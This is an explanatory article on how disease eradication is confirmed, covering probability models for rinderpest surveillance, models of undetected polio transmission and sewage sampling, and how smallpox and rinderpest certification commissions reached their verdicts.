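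The country also tests the blood of 300 herds a year and detects 95% of the infected herds it tests. If it selects the herds at random from the whole country, the survey has about a 25% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If it selects all 300 from the nomadic herds, the chance is about 54%, provided the assumption about risk is right. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* explains how Swiss veterinary researchers used scenario trees in this way, taking as many farms as possible from high-risk groups to keep their surveys small.

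If the reports and the targeted survey fail independently, the probability that both miss the infection is 0.57 × 0.46, or 26%. Together they have a sensitivity of 74%, although neither would be convincing alone.

Bayes' theorem then turns this sensitivity into a probability that the country is free. Each year also brings some risk that the virus has come back from abroad. If p is the probability of freedom at the end of one year and i is the probability of reintroduction, the next year starts at p × (1 − i). Starting from 50%, with a 5% risk of reintroduction each year, the results are:

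| Year | Probability of freedom before the year's evidence | After a year with no detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 79% |
| 2 | 75% | 92% |
| 3 | 87% | 96% |
| 4 | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 93% | 98% |

However long this country keeps surveying, its probability of being free from rinderpest will never rise much above 98%, because each year's new risk of reintroduction cancels out what that year's evidence adds. If it stops surveying after the fifth year, the probability falls to about 76% over the next five, because the old surveys cannot detect infection that has crossed the border since. Reducing the risk of reintroduction to 1% a year would raise the limit to 99.6%, so a country that already has decent surveillance may gain more from its neighbours' progress against the disease than from another survey.

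A scenario tree lets critics see every assumption and change it. But someone has to estimate its probabilities, such as how often a nomad would report a sick herd, and there may be very little data on this. Some steps are easier to model. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a retrospective study of wild polio in Nigeria, simulates how often a monthly sewage sample would fall within the period when an infected person is shedding virus.

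The 74% also depends on the reports and the survey failing independently. If fighting has closed the district where all ten infected herds are, the sensitivity is zero.

### Mild rinderpest in the Somali ecosystem

By the end of 1998, rinderpest survived in two areas of Africa. One was southern Sudan and the neighbouring part of Kenya. The other was the Somali ecosystem, an area across southern Somalia, north-eastern Kenya and part of Ethiopia where herders move cattle over the borders. Random surveys were difficult there, and the rinderpest was often mild.

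Cattle with mild rinderpest might have running eyes or diarrhoea for a few days and then recover. Many common diseases cause these symptoms, and some infected animals had none that a vet would notice. But the virus could become more dangerous again, and it usually made wild animals very ill. In 1994 and 1995, it killed about 60% of the buffalo in and around Kenya's Tsavo National Park. The first laboratory tests failed to confirm rinderpest, and FAO suggests that investigators might have ruled it out if the deaths had not looked so much like rinderpest.

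Veterinary services needed people who watched cattle every day, so they turned to herders. Most cattle-keeping peoples in eastern Africa had a name for rinderpest. Somalis in the Gedo region used several, including *shifow*, which refers to the running eyes. The Afar of Ethiopia called it *dugahabe*, meaning an empty cattle pen. Arab herders in Chad still described it as the most important cattle disease more than 14 years after it had last affected their herds. This long memory made herders' reports of no recent rinderpest more valuable, because people who could accurately describe an outbreak from 14 years ago would probably remember one from last year.

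FAO's guide to these interviews was designed to avoid suggesting answers to herders. The team introduced itself as studying cattle health in general and tried not to arrive in a vehicle that people knew from rinderpest campaigns. It asked herders which diseases their own cattle had now, then about diseases in the area, and finally about the worst diseases they could remember. Interviewers were not supposed to mention rinderpest until the herders did.

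If a herder brought up rinderpest, the team asked him to describe it and disregarded his report if he could not. If he could, they asked when and where he had seen it. A report counted for more if it came early in the conversation, because that suggested a current problem. If nobody mentioned rinderpest, interviewers could ask about it directly at the end, but FAO advised against treating the answers as data. Herders also drew maps on the ground to show where they grazed their cattle in each season and which other groups they met there, so the team could work out where an infection would have spread next.

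Like the smallpox teams that returned to risky districts, the rinderpest search teams deliberately went to remote and insecure places with few veterinary services. The virus was most likely to survive there, because vaccinators seldom came and herds mixed constantly. When herders reported a suspicious disease, the team was supposed to keep searching until it found a sick animal to sample. If it could not find one, it arranged blood tests in that area.

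Interviews with herders could miss mild strains of rinderpest, a weakness that mattered particularly for the Somali ecosystem. Some herders recognised rinderpest as a disease that kills cattle, so if their animals had diarrhoea and recovered, they would call it something else. FAO therefore told interviewers not to listen only for the disease's name, but to ask about every kind of diarrhoea and how the herders distinguished them. Several groups had been good observers of the mild form for decades, but interviewers could not assume this everywhere.

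Blood surveys could detect mild infections, since cattle that had them still developed antibodies. In Somalia, researchers used the locations of herds and the links between them to predict where rinderpest antibodies were most likely. *Risk mapping of Rinderpest sero-prevalence in Central and Southern Somalia* reports that later surveys found antibodies in the areas they had marked as high-risk. The share of cattle with antibodies then fell, and surveys in neighbouring parts of Kenya and Ethiopia found very few or none. The study calls this decline "consistent with virus extinction".

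That phrase is suitably cautious. If the virus had stopped spreading, calves born afterwards would have no antibodies, and the total would fall as older cattle died. But the total would also fall after vaccination ended, even if a little virus remained. Finding no antibodies in young cattle is much stronger evidence, because a virus that was still spreading would have infected some of them.

The last confirmed evidence of the virus came from the Kenyan part of the ecosystem in late 2001. Veterinarians then argued for years over whether the virus was still circulating. To settle the question, the African programme set up a joint unit for the three countries, the Somali Ecosystem Rinderpest Eradication Coordination Unit, which continued until OIE could recognise all three as free. Investigating each country separately would have been much less convincing, because a virus that had disappeared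 from Kenya might have crossed the border with a herd.

By 2009, Roeder and Rich were sure that the virus had gone. Roeder was not a neutral judge, having been secretary of FAO's eradication programme, but the time since the last detection supported their view. If each infection took about three weeks to lead to the next, a surviving chain of infection would have gone through about 140 generations between the last detection and the end of 2009. For all of them to go undetected, the virus would have had to cause only mild disease, without infecting buffalo or reaching the herds that teams were testing.

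Procedure delayed the global declarations until 2011 as much as doubt about Somalia did. OIE had to recognise every country as free of rinderpest, including some where the disease had disappeared long ago and the government had more urgent diseases to deal with. In 2009 Roeder and Rich worried that OIE might not accredit every country by the end of 2010, because the few remaining were increasingly hard to engage. FAO ended its field operations in October 2010, and the declarations followed the next year, almost ten years after the last detection.

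OIE's *Infection with rinderpest virus* bases the declaration on evidence of "no significant risk" that the virus remains in domestic or wild animals. Under the same rules, even one animal with antibodies counts as a suspected case, and a confirmed case suspends the world's free status. The world can regain that status within six months if the outbreak is quickly contained and the virus did not come from an undetected reservoir. If it did come from one, countries would have to start an eradication programme again and reassess which of them were free.

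## Estimating silent spread of polio

Antibodies in young cattle could reveal rinderpest that no herder had noticed. Blood tests are much less useful for polio, because vaccinated children have antibodies too and the tests can't show which virus produced them or when. The polio programme instead has to estimate how long the virus could keep spreading without paralysing a child whom health workers would find. Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues estimated this for four real places in *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* (2015). Researchers have built such mathematical models since the 1990s to help commissions decide when to certify eradication.

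### Infections without a paralysed child

Among people with no immunity, wild type 1 poliovirus paralyses about one in every 200 it infects. The ratio is about one in 1,000 for type 3 and one in 2,000 for type 2. Let q be the chance that a single infection causes paralysis. If infections are independent, the probability that n of them paralyse nobody is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for n gives the same formula as for the number of herds in a rinderpest survey:

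n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For type 1, q is 0.005 (one in 200) and n is 598. If health workers find only half of the paralysed children, the chance that an infection leads to a detected case falls to one in 400, and n roughly doubles.

| Poliovirus type | Infections per paralysed child | Infections before silence is less than 5% likely | The same, if health workers find half of the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
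| Type 1 | 200 | 598 | 1,197 |
| Type 3 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| Type 2 | 2,000 | 5,990 | 11,982 |

These numbers are too low for a vaccinated population, because people who have been vaccinated or previously infected are protected from paralysis but can still catch the virus and pass it on. If two out of three infections are in such people, about 1,800 type 1 infections could occur before the absence of paralysis cases became this unlikely. The injected vaccine, which contains killed virus, worsens the problem in one respect, because it protects children from paralysis without reliably stopping them from spreading the virus.

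Converting a number of infections into a length of time is also hard. If 50 people without immunity catch type 1 in every four-week period, 598 infections take about 11 months. If only ten do, they take more than four and a half years. But a virus that infects only ten people a month can easily die out by chance long before then, and the formula ignores this. Like the calculation for a silent smallpox chain, the formula gives only the probability of silence if the virus keeps spreading, whereas a commission needs the probability that the virus is still spreading, given the silence.

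### From simulated epidemics to a probability

Researchers estimate that probability with stochastic models, in which random draws decide events, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently. They divide a simulated population by age and immunity. At each small time step, the computer randomly draws how many people catch the virus, recover or lose some immunity. For each new infection in a person without immunity, it draws whether paralysis follows, and then whether surveillance finds the case. Researchers typically repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

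They then collect all the silences, meaning the periods after one detected case in which no other case comes to light. For any number of months t, they count the silences that lasted at least that long and check whether the virus was still spreading at month t:

confidence after t silent months = 1 − (silences of t months with the virus still spreading) / (all silences of t months)

Suppose that the virus eventually dies out in all 1,000 runs, so each run ends in a final silence. Twelve months into these final silences, the virus is still spreading in 60 runs. Another 200 silences, earlier in the runs, last at least twelve months but end with a new case, so the virus must have been spreading throughout. The virus is therefore present in 260 of the 1,200 silences that reach twelve months, and the confidence that it has gone is 78%. By 24 months, the virus is still spreading in only ten of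 the final silences, and only 20 of the earlier ones last that long. The confidence is then 1 − 30/1,020, or 97%.

In 2017 Vallejo and colleagues reported a 22% chance of at least three years between successive polio cases in an unvaccinated population of 10,000, even if surveillance found every case. Kalkowska and colleagues rebuilt the model in 2018 and pointed out that this percentage covered only runs with more than one detected case. It therefore measured how often long silences occur when transmission is known to continue, but officials applying a three-year rule don't know whether it is continuing. With a population of 10,000 and one set of assumptions about transmission, the rebuilt model produced a gap of more than three years in 5–6% of runs with more than one detected case, compared with 13–14% in the original. Vallejo and colleagues had by then published a correction, because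 they had miscalculated the average age of infection and so assumed that the virus spread unrealistically fast.

One weakness of the simulation method is that the prior probability is hidden in the choice of runs, whereas a sceptic and an optimist can put different priors into Bayes' theorem. Researchers mostly simulate populations in which vaccination is good enough to end transmission. In a 2019 study, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues left out the vaccination levels at which the virus never died out, because they could not calculate any confidence about its absence at those levels. A result of "95% after two years" therefore means that if vaccination is good enough to end transmission, two years without a detected case make it 95% likely that transmission has ended.

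This matters a lot when vaccination is almost good enough, but less when vaccination is very poor, because the virus then paralyses many children and long silences are rare.

### The models behind the three-year rule

The Americas had their last locally acquired case of wild polio in Peru in 1991, and a commission certified the region as free of wild polio in 1994. Debanne and Rowland later published a statistical analysis of the region's case records. According to Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, the analysis estimated that the chance of undetected transmission was less than 5% once four years had passed since the last confirmed case, about a year longer than the region had waited before certification.

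In a paper published in 1996, Eichner and Dietz instead simulated a population of 200,000 in a relatively poor country, assuming that everyone was equally likely to meet everyone else and that surveillance found every paralysed child. In this model, three years without a case gave 95% confidence that the virus had died out. WHO had already adopted a three-year rule, and *Effect of population partitioning* credits Eichner and Dietz with the first attempt to test it with a model. Their result gave the programme a better reason to keep the rule, which it included in its strategic plan for 2004–2008.

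A model of one evenly mixed town with perfect surveillance is a weak basis for a worldwide rule. In 2012 Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson varied that model's assumptions about immunity, vaccination campaigns and the seasons, and found that each affected how long silent spread could last. The ratio of infections to paralysis mattered so much that the three types of virus needed separate analyses. The model also left out a good deal, including imperfect surveillance, so they went on to simulate particular places.

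### Four places, and waits from five months to almost four years

The 2015 study covered two states in northern India, seven states in north-west Nigeria, Tajikistan after a large outbreak in 2010, and Israel after wild type 1 arrived there in 2013. The researchers calculated how many years without a detection would give 95% confidence, first with every paralysed child found and then with surveillance as good as they judged it to be:

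| Place | Virus | Every case found | Surveillance as the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern India | Wild type 1 | 0.67 years | 0.67 years |
| Northern India | Wild type 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Northern India | Vaccine-derived type 2 | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| North-west Nigeria | Wild type 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| North-west Nigeria | Wild type 3 | 2.83 | 3.75 |
| North-west Nigeria | Vaccine-derived type 2 | 2.08 | 2.33 |
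| Tajikistan | Wild type 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Israel | Wild type 1 | 1.25 | 0.92, with sewage sampling |

Tajikistan had the shortest wait of the four, despite having the worst surveillance. The researchers assumed that health workers had only a 20% chance of finding the first case, rising to 73% by the fifth as they looked harder. But the outbreak caused many cases in quick succession and led to an intense vaccination response, so five months without a detected case would have been very unusual if the virus had still been spreading.

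In north-west Nigeria, wild type 3 needed a longer wait than vaccine-derived type 2, even though type 3 paralyses twice as large a share of the people it infects. Vaccinators missed part of the population between 2010 and 2013, and in the model this let type 3 persist at a low level for a long time before it died out. The ratio of infections to paralytic cases therefore only partly explains these waits.

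The level of immunity explains much of the rest. Let R₀ be the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune, and let v be the share of people who are effectively immune. Each infection then leads on average to this many others:

R = R₀ × (1 − v)

The researchers put R₀ at 7.5 for type 1 in north-west Nigeria. If 80% of people are immune, R is 1.5, so the outbreak grows and children become paralysed. If 95% are immune, R is about 0.4 and the virus soon dies out. If 87% are immune, R is almost exactly 1, so each infection leads to about one more, and a small chain of infections can persist for years without paralysing anyone.

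Two years without a detected case are therefore the weakest evidence that polio is gone where vaccination has almost stopped transmission. In the Nigerian model, two vaccination rounds a year against type 2 kept immunity near the threshold for stopping transmission, so cases were very far apart but vaccine-derived type 2 never died out. Moving from three rounds to four in 2015 cut the wait for 95% confidence that transmission had ended from 2.33 years to 1.58. Better vaccination can shorten the wait even if surveillance stays the same.

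### Groups that outsiders seldom reach

A country can have high immunity on average and still contain a group that vaccinators and surveillance staff both miss. To study this, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues (2019) invented a population of one million in which a tenth of the people were poorly vaccinated. They assumed that surveillance found 95% of type 1 cases among everyone else, then varied how many it found in the poorly vaccinated group and how much that group mixed with the rest.

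If members of the group had a fifth of their contacts with outsiders, surveillance inside the group hardly mattered, because the virus spilled over often enough to paralyse children elsewhere, and health workers found them. If the group had no contact with outsiders and surveillance found only one in ten of its cases, reaching 95% confidence took almost six years. Smaller isolated groups took longer. At the same detection rate, it took slightly more than two years for a group of 500,000 and about nine for a group of 50,000.

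Smaller groups need longer waits because they have fewer cases. But a virus in a very small group soon runs out of people to infect, so at some size the danger must be greatest. The researchers looked for it by simulating completely isolated groups that had no vaccine and had lived with type 1 for a long time:

| People in the isolated group | Share of runs in which the virus lasted at least ten years |
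|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 20,000 | 34% |
| 30,000 | 63% |
| 40,000 | 79% |
| 50,000 | 88% |

In a group of 1,000, the virus never lasted longer than 16 months in 10,000 runs. A commission would have to wait longest for groups of around 20,000 people. At the study's birth rate of 2%, a group that size has about 400 births a year. If nearly every child eventually catches the virus, about two a year become paralysed, and surveillance that finds a tenth of them will detect about one every five years. In the study, reaching 95% confidence that the virus was gone took up to nine years for groups of 20,000–30,000. With perfect surveillance, the longest wait for a group of any size was about two and a half years.

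Nine years is probably too pessimistic for any real community, since few are completely cut off for that long. Transmission also varies with the seasons, and the virus is more likely to die out in the months when transmission slows. In a group of 20,000, adding a modest seasonal effect raised the chance that the virus would disappear within five years from about 64% to between 78% and 92%. If the virus reached people who had never been exposed to it, it infected nearly all of them at once and died out within two years.

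Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues concluded that three years without a case are enough for type 1 if surveillance is good everywhere, including in small groups. That seems right, but the condition is demanding, because a gap of 20,000 people can easily go unnoticed in national averages.

Their general conclusion also has wide support. *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* (Thompson and Kalkowska, 2020) found general agreement that three years without a detection give high confidence that transmission has stopped, if surveillance is good. The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because many came from these same researchers at one organization, Kid Risk, and used closely related models. If those models share a mistaken assumption, more studies using them won't reveal it.

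### What sewage sampling adds

Sewage tests can detect polio without waiting for the one infection in 200 that paralyses. In 2013 Israel found wild type 1 poliovirus in its sewage but had no paralysed children, because nearly all children there had received the injected vaccine. The 2015 model shows how easily surveillance of paralysis alone could have missed this. The virus died out soon after it arrived in about half of the runs, paralysed one person in another quarter, and spread for about a year without paralysing anyone in the remaining quarter. Adding sewage tests cut the wait from 1.25 years to 0.92 for 95% confidence that the virus had stopped spreading.

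A much larger effect appeared in Kalkowska, Badizadegan and Thompson, in *Modeling undetected live type 1 wild poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption*, a 2023 study of Pakistan and Afghanistan. It treated the two countries as a single area and divided each into a well-vaccinated population and a poorly vaccinated one:

| Surveillance in Pakistan and Afghanistan | Time to 95% confidence | Time to 99% confidence |
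|---|---|---|
| Every paralysed child found, no sewage tests | 1.58 years | 2.17 years |
| One in ten cases found in poorly vaccinated groups, no sewage tests | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Good surveillance of paralysis, with the best sewage sampling modelled | 0.25 | 0.33 |

According to the study's text, even the worst surveillance gives high confidence after three years. The table above uses the study's detailed results, in which this takes three years and three months, slightly longer than the old three-year rule.

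Sewage sampling can thus cut the wait to as little as three months, or not shorten it at all. The range is so wide because nobody knows how well the sampling sites match the places where the virus spreads. The researchers tried nine ways of representing the sites, and sampling worked best when they placed them among the poorly vaccinated groups. But they estimated that the real sites covered only about 3–4% of the two countries' people, and they lacked reliable population figures for many sites. A site cannot detect a virus outside the area that drains into it, and the most isolated communities often have no sewers. The three-month figure is best read as what very well placed sites could achieve, so a commission shouldn't use it as a waiting period.

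Sewage tests also delay the start of the count, because some people shed virus for more than 60 days and silent infections can continue after the last case of paralysis. New York State reported a polio case from a vaccine-derived type 2 strain in June 2022, and the last positive wastewater sample came in February 2023 (Kalkowska, Badizadegan and colleagues, 2024, *Modeling undetected poliovirus circulation following the 2022 outbreak in the United States*). The count there had to start eight months later than it would have if based on paralysis alone.

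Even with the later start, sewage sampling can bring 95% confidence sooner. Suppose that the last paralysed child falls ill in January and the last positive sewage sample comes in September. With perfect surveillance of paralysis and no sewage tests, officials would reach 95% confidence in August of the following year. With the best sewage sampling, they would reach it in December of the first year. But if the sampling sites were in the wrong places, the record could be just as clean by that December and be much weaker evidence that the virus was gone.

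### Nigeria before and after 2016

Nigeria was a real-world test of these models. Its last known case of wild polio had been in Kano state in July 2014, and by 2015 officials wanted to know whether the virus was gone.

In *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, Famulare (2015) used historical rates of polio and allowed for uncertainty about both transmission and detection. His work suggested that about 14 months without a detected case would be enough for high confidence that the virus had been eliminated. It was also the source of the cautious 93% estimate for Africa.

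In *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria*, McCarthy, Chabot-Couture and Shuaib (2016) simulated about 800,000 children under five, each representing roughly two real ones. They chose Kano because it had five of Nigeria's six cases in 2014. They fitted the model to cases from 2003 to 2009, projected it forward and compared the result with more recent cases. The model gave a 91% probability that type 1 had gone from Kano by October 2015, which would rise above 99% after another year without a detected case. They added that the result could serve as an "upper bound" on the probability that type 1 had gone from all of Africa.

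New polio cases appeared in Borno in the summer of 2016, before the Kano paper came out on 29 September.

The event did not disprove either estimate, since things with a 7% or 9% chance do sometimes happen. The Kano figure may have been right for Kano, and it was correct to call it an upper bound for Africa, which could not be free of the virus unless Kano was. But the true figure for Africa could have been much lower than 91%. If Borno had independently had an 80% chance of being free, the chance that both states were free would have been only 73%.

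The more serious problem was that McCarthy and colleagues treated Kano as the hardest case because other Nigerian states had gone even longer without a reported case. A long gap is encouraging where surveillance is good, but in Borno, where some areas were closed, it partly reflected a lack of surveillance. Modellers naturally concentrate on places with plenty of cases because they need data to fit their models, and this draws them away from the places where the virus could most easily spread undetected.

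The Kano model also treated every child who had recovered from an infection or responded to the vaccine as completely immune, so it could not represent silent spread through reinfection. An early version, in which all of Kano's children mixed together, fitted the shape of past outbreaks only if it assumed that the virus paralysed about one in 1,650 infected people. With the accepted ratio of one in 200, it predicted roughly eight times too many cases of paralysis. The researchers then divided the state into local populations, partly to see whether this would explain the difference.

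A 2021 paper by Kalkowska and Thompson, *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*, which shares its main title with the 2015 study, added Borno's closed areas to the model. It simulated Borno and neighbouring Yobe with two groups that became completely isolated in 2015, and surveillance found none of their cases from that year on. In 19.5% of the runs, which started from conditions in January 2014, the virus survived at a low level and caused an outbreak in 2016.

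When the first new case appeared, the two states had gone 2.18 years without a detection. Using the researchers' best estimate of access, 95% confidence would have taken 2.42 years, so a commission using this model would have been right to keep waiting. But if the virus had stayed hidden for another three months, the improved model would also have given 95% confidence while it was still spreading.

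The researchers knew about the outbreak when they built the model, which makes its success less impressive. But the closed areas were already known in 2015, so someone could have run a similar model then. A one-in-five chance of a hidden outbreak would have been a good reason for caution.

The same paper also estimated how long after the last Borno case, in August 2016, it would take to reach 95% confidence that transmission had stopped. It would take about two years with the best estimates of access, or up to 3.4 years with the most pessimistic ones. The researchers expected high confidence by mid-2020 if nobody found the virus. When Kalkowska, Badizadegan and Thompson surveyed the evidence in 2022, the only recent wild cases outside Pakistan and Afghanistan were in Malawi and Mozambique, and their virus was genetically linked to Pakistan. This gives the forecast some support, but the evidence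 would look the same if the estimated wait were much longer than necessary.

Under the paper's most pessimistic assumptions, confidence that type 3 had stopped circulating reached 95% after about three years without a detection, but 99% only after six and a half. Type 3 was last detected in November 2012, so more than six and a half years had passed when the global commission certified its eradication in October 2019.

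### Pakistan and Afghanistan after 2021

In late 2021, type 1 poliovirus seemed close to disappearing from its last two countries. Vaccination had intensified after the disruption of the COVID-19 pandemic, and both paralysis cases and positive sewage samples had fallen sharply. Kalkowska, Badizadegan and Thompson chose scenarios that fitted this decline. They assumed that each campaign would reach 36% of children in the poorly vaccinated groups, and that this improvement would last. The virus then died out during 2022 in their underlying model, and eventually in at least 99.9% of the random runs.

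One scenario introduced the improved vaccination three months later than the other. With the worst surveillance, it took 2.67 years to be 95% confident that the virus had gone in the delayed scenario, compared with 3.25 years in the other. The delay let the virus infect more people, so health workers had more cases to find. A shorter wait therefore doesn't by itself show that a campaign went better.

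The virus did not in fact die out in 2022. The researchers acknowledged in the paper that by May, new cases and positive sewage samples had shown it was still spreading. The Hindu reported 20 cases in Pakistan and two in Afghanistan in 2022, and six in each country in 2023. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported a warning from WHO's emergency committee that the virus was reinfecting old reservoirs such as Karachi and Kandahar. It also reported that strains seen mainly in Afghanistan in 2022 were appearing in Pakistan in 2023, which supports the decision to model the countries together. Both countries were still reporting cases in 2026. Mbaeyi and colleagues state that Pakistan has never interrupted transmission of type 1.

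This record is evidence against the assumption that better vaccination would last. It does not directly test the estimated waiting times, which apply only after a silence begins, because the two countries together never had a long enough silence. The researchers had said that they did not model "wavering levels of commitment". This was a large omission, because uneven vaccination can hold immunity near the threshold where silent chains last longest. The Taliban's ban on house-to-house vaccination has made the assumption of sustained improvement even harder to defend.

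The silence in Pakistan's core reservoirs lasted nearly 13 months before the virus spread there again, more than four times the best-case wait of three months for sewage sampling. This was the closest thing to a test of the optimistic figures for that method. It does not refute the model's figure, which covers both countries together, because the virus was still spreading elsewhere in Pakistan. But anyone who had applied the three-month figure to Karachi alone could have wrongly believed the city was safe for over nine months.

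When the two countries stop detecting polio, researchers will have to rerun the model with the immunity and surveillance at that time, because the 2021 estimates assumed a level of vaccination that the countries did not sustain. The main uncertainty will again be how many children live where neither vaccinators nor surveillance staff can go.

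## How commissions reach a verdict and what a mistake would cost

A model can estimate the probability that a virus is gone, but somebody still has to decide whether that probability is high enough and convince governments that had no part in the calculation. The smallpox, rinderpest and polio programmes all gave this job to expert committees.

WHO's smallpox staff learned from the earlier campaigns against malaria and *Aedes aegypti* that a visiting team can't establish eradication on its own, because it sees only a tiny part of the country. The team has to rely on records the national health service has compiled, and use its visit to judge how far to trust them.

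### From a country report to a verdict

The health service first wrote a country report, often with help from WHO. The report described how the country had ended transmission, how regularly clinics reported, what searches had found and which specimens had gone to laboratories. WHO's Smallpox Eradication unit then judged whether the country was ready. If it was, an international commission came to test the report.

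Good experts could rarely leave their jobs for more than three or four weeks, so the visits were short. According to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, members usually spent two or three days in the capital reviewing the report. They then split into teams of one or two and travelled for one to three weeks, mostly to places with poor records or an unusual risk of smallpox. The members themselves decided each day which villages and clinics to see, and officials couldn't easily prepare every district they might choose.

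The commissions asked whether a country's health workers would have noticed smallpox if it had spread there in the previous two years. They did not try to search the country again.

From 1974, WHO asked every commission to conclude either that it was satisfied the country had eradicated smallpox or that it would be satisfied once the country had taken certain measures. No commission could simply reject a country. A commission that reached the second conclusion still withheld the certificate, but it also told the government what to do next, whereas a flat refusal might only have started an argument.

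WHO decided that 79 countries needed special measures. International commissions certified 63 of them, with 76 experts from 48 countries taking part. For the other 16, a later Global Commission relied on expert visits or detailed reports. Everywhere else, it accepted a signed government statement that there had been no smallpox for at least two years. A signed statement is weak evidence, but WHO accepted these mainly from countries like Iceland, where hidden smallpox was very unlikely.

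### Brazil's chairman and Indonesia's sceptics

The first commission visited South America in August 1973, and it was a poor start. The continent's last case had been in Brazil, so Brazil's records mattered most. The Brazilian government insisted that its own Secretary of Public Health, Alfredo Bica, chair the commission. He had also directed the communicable diseases division of WHO's regional office. Several other members had worked in the eradication programme.

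WHO's unit made things worse by giving the commission no detailed plan, and the members examined the records superficially. They then certified the continent but recommended that routine vaccination continue. This made the verdict almost useless for its main purpose, because a government that keeps vaccinating everyone gains very little from knowing that the disease is gone.

The commission was right about smallpox, but that doesn't show that it worked well. The evidence was probably better than the commission's use of it. For instance, smallpox teams had travelled through the Brazilian Amazon basin with the malaria service, vaccinating people and asking about cases.

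WHO chose Paul Wehrle, an American paediatrician with long experience of smallpox, to chair the April 1974 commission in Indonesia. He had visited beforehand to look for weaknesses in surveillance and help plan how to correct them. After that visit, health staff searched high-risk areas and collected written declarations from the chiefs of tens of thousands of villages.

WHO also asked the governments of Australia and Malaysia to nominate members, because hidden smallpox in Indonesia would have threatened their countries first. Both nominees arrived doubting that Indonesia was free of the disease. One had recently heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought smallpox almost certainly persisted in the slums of Jakarta. WHO's staff were pleased, because a verdict these two accepted would convince more people elsewhere.

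They had a good reason to think so. Suppose a country has an even chance of being free of smallpox. A friendly assessor approves every country that is free, but also 80% of those that aren't, so his approval raises the probability that the country is free only from 50% to 56%. A sceptic approves 70% of free countries and 10% of infected ones, so her approval raises it to 88%. She will turn down some countries that deserve a certificate, but they can collect more evidence and ask again.

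The Indonesian commission wasn't fully independent either. One member, Julie Sulianti Saroso, was in charge of disease control at Indonesia's health ministry. WHO had debated her appointment at length, and later commissions included nationals of the country under review only in special circumstances. But she opened the first session by inviting her colleagues to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries", and the government kept to this. Later commissions treated it as a precedent.

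WHO continued to choose one or two members from countries that would suffer if the verdict was wrong. This works well if neighbours mostly fear each other's diseases, but it is less reassuring where both want a certificate. A Burmese expert helped to assess Bangladesh in 1977 while a Bangladeshi helped to assess Burma, so each had some reason to be lenient.

### A global commission, and China

By 1977, WHO faced a similar problem. If its smallpox staff decided how much evidence was enough, critics could say they were judging their own work. So that October, WHO brought together 17 outside experts to advise on what evidence each country should provide. The following year, most of them joined the Global Commission for the Certification of Smallpox Eradication, chaired by the Australian virologist Frank Fenner.

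The Global Commission was less independent than this suggests. D. A. Henderson, who had run the programme until February 1977, was a member. His successor, Isao Arita, was its secretary, and Arita's unit drafted its final report with the help of a consultant. Twelve members reviewed the draft in October 1979, and the full commission debated it for four days in December. Some overlap was hard to avoid, because the people who knew smallpox best had mostly worked on eradicating it. But the overlap makes the commission's agreement with WHO weaker evidence than the agreement of a body with no ties to the programme would have been.

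The commission found it hardest to stand firm on China, because it thought from the start that the country was probably free of smallpox. In 1977 and 1978, the Chinese government declined to nominate members and turned down a proposed visit. *The Completion of Global Certification* suggests that Chinese officials saw no need for anyone to check an achievement nearly two decades old. In November 1978, the government sent WHO a two-page statement.

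The next month, the commission said it was confident that China had interrupted transmission, but it put off certification. This was sensible, because its members could be convinced themselves without having evidence that would persuade a foreign health minister to stop vaccinating.

Personal contacts finally led to an invitation. Fenner and Joel Breman, a WHO epidemiologist, visited Beijing, Shanghai and the south-western province of Yunnan in July 1979. They found detailed local records of outbreaks from more than 20 years before. In a survey of Yunnan's border counties, where China had recorded its last endemic cases, nobody under 20 had pockmarks. They couldn't get to Tibet, so Chinese staff surveyed 15,661 people there in August and found pockmarks on 125, all aged 20 or over.

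Arita wrote to the commission's members that same month, before the Tibetan results had reached WHO. They could approve certification immediately, approve it but wait for the December meeting, or send other comments. He didn't offer a plain "no" as an option. Eight wanted to certify China immediately, five preferred to wait and six did not reply. The commission waited, received the report on Tibet, and certified China on 9 December 1979, the last day of its last meeting.

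China's account of when smallpox had ended kept moving later:

| When WHO learned | What it learned |
|---|---|
| May 1973 | China had achieved eradication by 1959 |
| November 1978 | The last case was in March 1960 |
| July 1979 | The last endemic cases were in 1961 |
| From 1984 | Variolators had caused outbreaks between 1962 and 1965 |

Those outbreaks caused 318 known cases in Inner Mongolia and neighbouring Shanxi province. The variolators had stored smallpox virus in sealed jars of honey and kept it alive by infecting their own children every year. When vaccine ran short in the early 1960s, parents turned to them, and the virus spread.

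China's surveillance had worked. Zhao Kai, a scientist at the national vaccine institute, investigated the outbreaks and recovered the virus from both the patients and the variolators' material. He was also one of the three scientists who prepared the country report that Fenner and Breman reviewed in 1979, yet WHO didn't hear of the outbreaks for another five years. It isn't clear why.

A commission can test whether health workers would notice a disease, but it is much harder to test whether officials would report it. The best protection is evidence that doesn't pass through those officials. A pockmark survey in Inner Mongolia might have found scarred teenagers, but the surveys covered Yunnan and Tibet. China had told the commission about 126 cases that followed variolation in Yunnan in 1958, so it would have been reasonable to ask whether the same had happened elsewhere.

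The verdict still stands. Certification came fourteen years after the last of these cases, and no natural smallpox has appeared in China since. But the margin was four years shorter than the commission thought.

### Rinderpest's joint committee

FAO and OIE set up a joint committee on rinderpest in June 2009, using smallpox certification as the model. The committee's job was to look for gaps in the evidence and tell the heads of both organizations whether they could declare the world free of the disease. By May 2011, OIE had recognised 198 countries and territories as free.

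The joint FAO/OIE committee on rinderpest had seven members from six countries. Its final report, which FAO published with the declaration of eradication, lists four meetings, lasting seven days in all, and one workshop, but no field visits. OIE therefore had to do the main scrutiny of each country, and the committee's role was closer to an auditor's than to that of the smallpox teams that went from village to village.

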